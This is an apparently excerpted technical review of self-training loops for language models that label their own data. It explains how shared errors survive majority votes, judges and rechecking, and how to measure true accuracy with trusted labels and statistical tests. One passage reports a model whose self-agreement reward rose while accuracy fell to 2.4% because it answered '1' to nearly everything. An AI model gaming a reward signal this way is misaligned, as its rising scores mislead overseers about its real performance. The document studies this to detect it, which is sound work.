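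Every part of this process uses the majority answer as the reference. If most of the solver's attempts skip checking the conditions, the one attempt that checks them counts as the failure. The diagnosis then describes correct reasoning as an error, and the problem-writer creates more problems like it. High agreement can make DiagEvo mark the supposed weakness as mastered when the solver has only become consistently wrong. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a shared error can pass both filters.

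### Steadier labels from the same model

Other methods are meant to get a better label from the solver itself. Wei and colleagues describe two from 2026. Co-rewarding uses agreement across different versions of a question, labels from a slowly updated teacher, or both. Self-Harmony uses the harmonic mean to combine the votes on a question with the votes on its variants.

Suppose a wrong answer gets 60% of the votes on the original wording and 10% on a paraphrase, while the right answer gets 35% on each. A vote on the original wording picks the wrong answer. Self-Harmony picks the right one, because the harmonic mean of its two shares is 35%, compared with 17% for the wrong answer. Paraphrasing works here because the mistake depends on the wording. An error in the solver's mathematics will probably appear in both versions.

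A slowly updated teacher is a running average of the solver's past weights. If each training step moves the teacher 1% of the way towards the current solver, it takes 69 steps to close half the gap after the solver suddenly changes. A brief swing in the solver therefore has little effect on the labels. But the teacher starts with the solver's original mistakes, and it also picks up any new mistake that lasts long enough.

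AERO labels problems by having the model recheck its own answers. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and AERO takes the two most common answers. It shows the model each answer separately, warns that the solution is probably wrong, and has the model solve the problem again. If both new attempts give the same answer, that answer becomes the label. Otherwise, AERO drops the problem.

| Round | Majority vote | AERO's correction method |
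|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70.0% | 72.3% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| 4 | 43.3% | 61.0% |
| 5 | 35.1% | 50.9% |

The correction method was up to 20 points more accurate than majority voting, but half of its labels were still wrong by the fifth round. Part of its lead may come from dropping problems, probably the harder ones. Gao and colleagues don't specify whether the majority-vote figures include those problems.

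AERO also trains the checker as the loop runs, using corrections that turned a rejected answer into the accepted label. Without this training, the 7B model's best average across the benchmarks fell from 48.5% to 48.1%. Using majority votes as labels lowered it to 46.9%, so the checking procedure contributed more than the checker's training did.

The warning can lead the model to change a careless answer, but the checker and the solver are the same model, so a systematic error can survive both corrections, as it could in multi-sample verification. Training the checker on labels that the loop has accepted may make it more likely to accept the same error again.

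### A judge that trains in the loop

Majority votes don't work for tasks such as writing a letter, where no two good answers are the same. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model, the judge, to score each answer. The solver learns to get high scores, and the problem-writer learns to write tasks on which the solver scores badly.

A fixed judge eventually stops being useful, because it can't tell good answers from even better ones. J-Zero therefore retrains the judge in every round on pairs of answers. To avoid using the judge's own scores as labels, Chu and colleagues decide which answer counts as better from how the models produced it:

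- The solver's answer should be better than the problem-writer's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
- An answer assembled from several smaller steps should be better than the solver's answer in one go.

The judge is trained to minimise −log σ(*J*⁺ − *J*⁻), where *J*⁺ and *J*⁻ are its scores for the supposedly better and worse answers, and σ turns the difference into a probability.

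Chu and colleagues checked the pairs with a separate language model, Claude Opus 4.8. Agreement on the first kind was 88% in the first round and later fell to about 66%. Agreement on the second kind was only 21% in the first round and stayed below half until the fourth round, then reached 70% to 80%. Splitting up a task didn't improve the solver's answers until the solver was competent at the small steps. J-Zero used equal numbers of both kinds, so by this measure about 45% of the judge's first training pairs were the wrong way round.

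The judge improved the results anyway. The table gives a 4B solver's average scores on mathematics, general reasoning and following precise instructions (first column) and on open-ended tasks (second column).

| Method | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero, fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero, judge trained in the loop | 54.4 | 20.8 |

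The full version kept improving through all ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked in the second. The version with a fixed judge kept pace with the full version for three rounds and then levelled off. It achieved most of the gain on checkable tasks, but training the judge mattered more on open-ended ones. With a 3B Llama solver, J-Zero's lead over R-Zero was much smaller, at 1.1 points on checkable tasks and 0.3 on open-ended ones.

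J-Zero's judge is an existing reward model that had already learned to compare answers, even though the method's name refers to "zero data". R-Zero had no such source of information. Chu and colleagues also picked each method's best round by its benchmark scores, which inflates the results for every method.

The judge can inherit errors from the other two models through its training pairs. The problem-writer and the solver start as copies of one model, so a misconception from the original training can appear in both answers. Comparing the answers then doesn't reveal the error. An answer assembled from small steps can present the same misconception at greater length and more convincingly, and the judge learns to prefer that answer.

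In an independent test on pairs where the better answer was written more plainly than the worse one, the judge's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% over the ten rounds, so it had not simply learned to reward polished writing. However, language models graded the open-ended benchmarks, and they may share some of the judge's preferences.

### Checks from outside the loop

*Absolute Zero* gets its labels by running code, so they don't depend on any model's predictions. According to Yu and colleagues' summary, the solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and the problem-writer gets 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver never succeeds.

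This reward also favours hard tasks, but difficulty no longer makes the labels less reliable, because the computer produces the same result however often the solver is wrong. If the solver repeats a mistake in nine attempts out of ten, the mistake earns no reward, whereas under R-Zero it would win the vote. R-Zero's filter would discard that problem because too many of the answers agree, but a mistake repeated seven times would pass the filter and become a training label.

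Better labels didn't automatically lead to better test scores. Huang and colleagues compared the two systems on the same models.

| Model and test | Start | *Absolute Zero* | R-Zero |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 42.6 | 46.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 48.6 | 52.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, general reasoning | 26.3 | 29.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, general reasoning | 32.0 | 34.4 | 34.5 |
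| OctoThinker-3B, general reasoning | 7.5 | 16.0 | 11.1 |

R-Zero trained on mathematics problems and Absolute Zero on code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label quality. A model may gain more on mathematics tests from partly mislabelled mathematics than from correctly labelled code. Yu and colleagues also list both systems among those that often stop improving early. Even with correct labels, a problem-writer can still return to the same familiar kinds of task.

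A proof checker can play the same role in mathematics, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Both kinds of check apply only to the formal version of a task. If a model turns "at least three" into "more than three" when it writes the program or the theorem, the computer will check answers against the wrong condition, and a solver that misreads the phrase the same way will receive the full reward.

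## How can a loop's real accuracy be measured while it runs?

The reliable way to measure a loop's real accuracy is to test both models on trusted labels that neither has trained on, directly or through the other's pseudo-labels. Loss, confidence and agreement are easy to compute, but they mainly show how well the models fit the labels the loop produces.

### Why the usual signals can improve while accuracy falls

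If a pseudo-label is wrong, the training loss still falls as the model learns the mistake, and in reinforcement learning the reward rises for the same reason.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked a small language model that was rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers to mathematics problems. The average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to nearly every problem, which was correct for about 2.4% of them. On one problem, a model trained this way correctly worked out −5/3 and then gave 1 as its final answer. The same weights produce the answers to all problems, so each reward for "1" made that answer more likely on other problems, where it then received more votes.

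The problem was harder to see in a larger model, with 14 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%, slightly below where it started.

A model's high confidence is also weak evidence that its answer is correct. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 attempts at each question per run. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A smaller version of the model was less consistent but slightly more accurate. Consistency predicted correctness in every test, but only weakly.

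Agreement between different models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Using better models doesn't necessarily solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to agree more often when both were wrong.

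### When agreement limits the error

Agreement between the two models is evidence of accuracy if their views are conditionally independent given the true class, as Blum and Mitchell assumed. The predictions are then linked only through the true class, so frequent agreement means that both must carry information about it. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001) used this in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* to derive a bound on error that needs only unlabelled data.

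Among the cases that model *B* puts in class *i*, let d_i be the share that model *A* puts in another class. If d_i is below one half for every class, and unlabelled data are unlimited, then

*A*'s error rate on class *i* ≤ d_i / (1 − 2·d_i)

With 5% disagreement, the error is at most 5.6%. The full theorem adds an allowance for sampling error, which is larger for more complex models, and it lets a model leave a case unclassified. The condition fails if both models put everything in one class, because *B* then supplies no cases of the other classes. But the bound can't rule out that both models have swapped the class names, so someone has to check a few true labels. Dasgupta and colleagues say the independence assumption is at best approximately true in practice.

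The bound can fail badly when the models share errors. Suppose two classifiers label 2,000 web pages, half of them course pages, and their mistakes are split equally between the two classes.

| | *B* right | *B* wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| *A* right | 1,500 | 50 |
| *A* wrong | 50 | 400 |

The classifiers agree on 95% of the pages and are both wrong on 20%. Each has an error rate of 22.5%, four times the 5.6% that the bound would allow.

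For two classes, the earlier formula for shared error can be rearranged to give the size of the gap, as in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021):

*A*'s accuracy − agreement = *B*'s error rate − 2 × shared error

Here the gap is 22.5% − 40% = −17.5 points, so agreement overstates *A*'s accuracy by 17.5 points. Agreement equals *A*'s accuracy only if *A* shares exactly half of *B*'s errors, and training on each other's labels tends to raise the fraction they share.

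Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the shared error into two parts. If the models' error rates are p_A and p_B, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

shared error = p_A·p_B + ρ·√(p_A(1 − p_A)·p_B(1 − p_B))

If errors in the web-page example were independent, they would overlap on only 5.1% of pages. Their correlation is 0.86. Gorbett and colleagues compared how 15 language models judged the same true and false claims, using simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation.

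Some shared errors can be detected without labels. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that it is greater, they must share an error. Counting such contradictions gives a minimum for the shared error. But if both models accept only the false statement, their answers look the same as agreement on the truth, so unlabelled answers can't rule out that everything they agree on is false.

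On three datasets, 8% to 37% of what pairs of models jointly accepted was false, but only 2% to 11% could be proved false from contradictions alone. Training the models to be consistent could remove the contradictions without correcting the errors.

### How many trusted labels a test needs

A test on trusted labels avoids these problems, but a small one can miss a gradual decline. It is most efficient to test every round on the same cases and compare the results case by case. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison because cases that are hard for one model are usually hard for another, so the shared difficulty cancels out.

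Let *a* be the share of test cases that the model got right before and now gets wrong, and *b* the share that went the other way. The accuracy has fallen by *a* − *b*, and with *n* test cases the standard error of that fall is about

√([a + b − (a − b)²] / n)

The table applies this to a fall from 80% to 78%, showing how many labels give a 50% or 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

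| Test cases that change between right and wrong | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | 480 | 970 |
| 10% | 960 | 1,950 |
| 20% | 1,920 | 3,920 |
| Different test cases in each round | 3,180 per round | 6,510 per round |

A test set of 500 labeled examples will often miss a two-point fall in accuracy, even with paired comparisons. If accuracy falls by two points in each of five rounds, the same test set will probably reveal the total fall of ten points, but by then the models will have trained on several rounds of worse labels.

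Language models add another source of noise because they can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that this usually adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does. Averaging several answers per question can therefore remove the need for some extra labels. On a programming test with 164 questions, averaging reduced the smallest detectable difference from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

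An accuracy curve can be smooth over many rounds even if the test is imprecise. The test uses the same questions every round, so the curve doesn't show how much the result would change with different ones.

Related test cases also provide less information than independent ones. Miller found that accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. A test with independent questions would need only about a ninth as many for the same precision. When a loop generates questions from documents, labeling one question from each of many documents gives a more precise estimate than labeling many questions from a few.

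### Choosing the best round

A small trusted test set can also show when to stop training. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model trained on its own majority answers peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then got worse, and the paper recommends using a small labelled set to find the peak. But the best round's score on that set will tend to be too high, because the round may have scored best partly by luck.

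Suppose ten rounds all have a true accuracy of 80%, and for any two of them, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of the test cases. With 1,000 test cases, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.1 points too high on average. With 500 cases, it will be about 1.5 points too high. Several of the trials described earlier chose their best round by taking the highest test score.

The remedy is to choose the round on one labelled set and measure that round's accuracy on another. Iterated generalised cross-validation is another way to choose the round in loops that don't select pseudo-labels by confidence.

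### Estimating accuracy with cross-prediction

Unlabelled cases can make a small trusted sample more informative. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) predict the missing labels, then use the known ones to correct for the predictions' average error.

To apply this to a loop, let *y* be 1 if model *A*'s answer to a case is wrong and 0 if it is right. People check *n* randomly chosen cases, and another *N* cases remain unchecked. Cross-fitting with *K* folds on the checked cases then gives *K* extra models, which predict *y* from information such as the two main models' answers and confidence. If f_j is the extra model trained without fold *j*, the estimated error rate is

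(1/KN)·Σ_j Σ_i f_j(unchecked case i) − (1/n)·Σ_j Σ_(i in fold j) [f_j(checked case i) − y_i]

The first term is the average prediction on the unchecked cases, and the second is the average amount by which held-out predictions are too high on the checked cases. Suppose the predicted error rate is 12% on 20,000 unchecked cases and 13% on 500 checked ones, but people find that *A* is wrong on 21% of the checked cases. The predictions are 8 points too low there, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 8% = 20%.

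This correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the extra models miss the same mistakes as *A* and *B*. Poor predictions only make it less precise. The 95% confidence interval is approximately

estimate ± 1.96·√(σ_f²/N + σ_d²/n)

where σ_f² is the variance of the predictions and σ_d² is the variance of the gap between prediction and truth. If these are 0.05 and 0.12 in the example, the interval is ±3.1 points, compared with ±3.6 for the 500 checked cases alone. The predictions are worth about 180 extra labels. They would be worth less if the models were confident in their shared errors, because those errors would be harder to predict.

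For large samples, the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time if the checked and unchecked cases are independent draws from one population and the extra models' predictions stabilize as the data grow. Zrnic and Candès note that the second condition is hard to verify for complex models, although in their experiments the intervals contained the true value as often as intended.

A loop can easily violate the first condition. If *A* has trained on the checked cases, they no longer represent the unchecked ones. If a problem-writer changes the questions every round, people must check a new random sample each round. Each interval also applies only to a round chosen in advance, so picking the round with the lowest estimate brings back the selection bias.

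### A practical case: the WEAR challenge

The 2026 WEAR challenge asked entrants to identify a person's activity in each second of an outdoor workout, using data from a head-mounted camera and a motion sensor on one limb. *An Error Budget for Shuffled Multimodal Windows in the 3rd WEAR Challenge* (Kooklan, 2026) describes a system built after the official deadline. The system's later stages train on held-out predictions from earlier stages, and it uses some of its own predictions as labels, though it isn't a two-model loop.

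In the training data, 1,531 seconds were labelled "no activity" although two people were exercising. Kooklan relabelled 112 of them using a record of the session and the other 1,419 using predictions from models that hadn't trained on that person. The scores below are F-scores averaged over 19 classes, with 1 as the maximum.

| Treatment of the mislabelled seconds | Score |
|---|---:|
| Keep the original labels | 0.9368 |
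| Leave them out of training | 0.9374 |
| Relabel them | 0.9381 |

Relabelling improved on the original labels by 0.0013, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0035, so the gain could be zero. Kooklan calculated the interval by resampling the 22 participants, because seconds from the same person are closely related. Changing the random seed in one part of the system moved the score by up to 0.0007.

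The held-out predictions probably contained a systematic error. The system limited how long each activity could last, but this person had apparently repeated several activities. The system marked only 415 of the 1,419 seconds as exercise, while a version of the classifier without the limit marked 634. Nobody had independent labels to check either figure.

The models that produced the pseudo-labels had trained on the other participants, so information about the test labels could leak into training. Kooklan therefore treats 0.9374 as the conservative estimate and says the higher score may be "slightly optimistic".

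Choosing settings on the test data had a larger effect. When Kooklan chose them without using the fold being tested, the score fell from 0.9381 to 0.9359. Kooklan also tuned some of the settings using the challenge website's score on the public part of the test. Over nine submissions, that score rose by 0.0039, but the score on the hidden part rose by only 0.0008.

### What to log in each round

| Measurement | Fault it can reveal | What it can miss |
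|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out anchor data, by subgroup | Rare or difficult cases get worse while the average improves | Small changes in small subgroups |
| Share of predictions in each class, on a fixed set of inputs | One class or answer takes over | Errors in opposite directions that cancel out |
| False agreement in a random, checked sample | The models learn each other's mistakes | Errors that the checker also makes |

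It is useful to divide the anchor data by difficulty. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majority answers rose sharply on harder benchmarks. But small subgroups give only a rough warning. In a subgroup with 100 labels, if 10% of the answers change between right and wrong, accuracy has to fall by about 6 points to stand out from chance. Testing ten subgroups at the 5% level also gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm per round.

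The proportion of predictions in each class can be measured without labels, and tracking it would have revealed the model that answered "1" to everything long before it finished training. The inputs must stay the same from round to round, because otherwise a change in the proportions may only reflect a change in the data.

To measure false agreement, people have to check cases where the models agree, which a review of disagreements leaves out. In the CrossFit experiments, false agreement in the smaller model's unmodified loop rose from 0.4% to 6.1% in three rounds. In a random sample of 200 answers, that would be an increase from about one case to about twelve.

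For the same effort, a detector can find more of the false claims that both models agree on. When Gorbett and colleagues trained one on known false agreements, 31% to 48% of the agreed claims it ranked as most suspicious were false, compared with 5% to 18% of randomly chosen agreed claims. The detector worked much less well on unfamiliar datasets. The claims it selects also can't be used to estimate the overall rate of false agreement, so part of the sample should stay random.

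The people checking should also record the type of each mistake. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct reward labels left the direction of a training update intact, but reversing the same share according to a common rule destroyed it. Twelve false agreements with the same cause are therefore a stronger reason to stop the loop than twelve unrelated ones.
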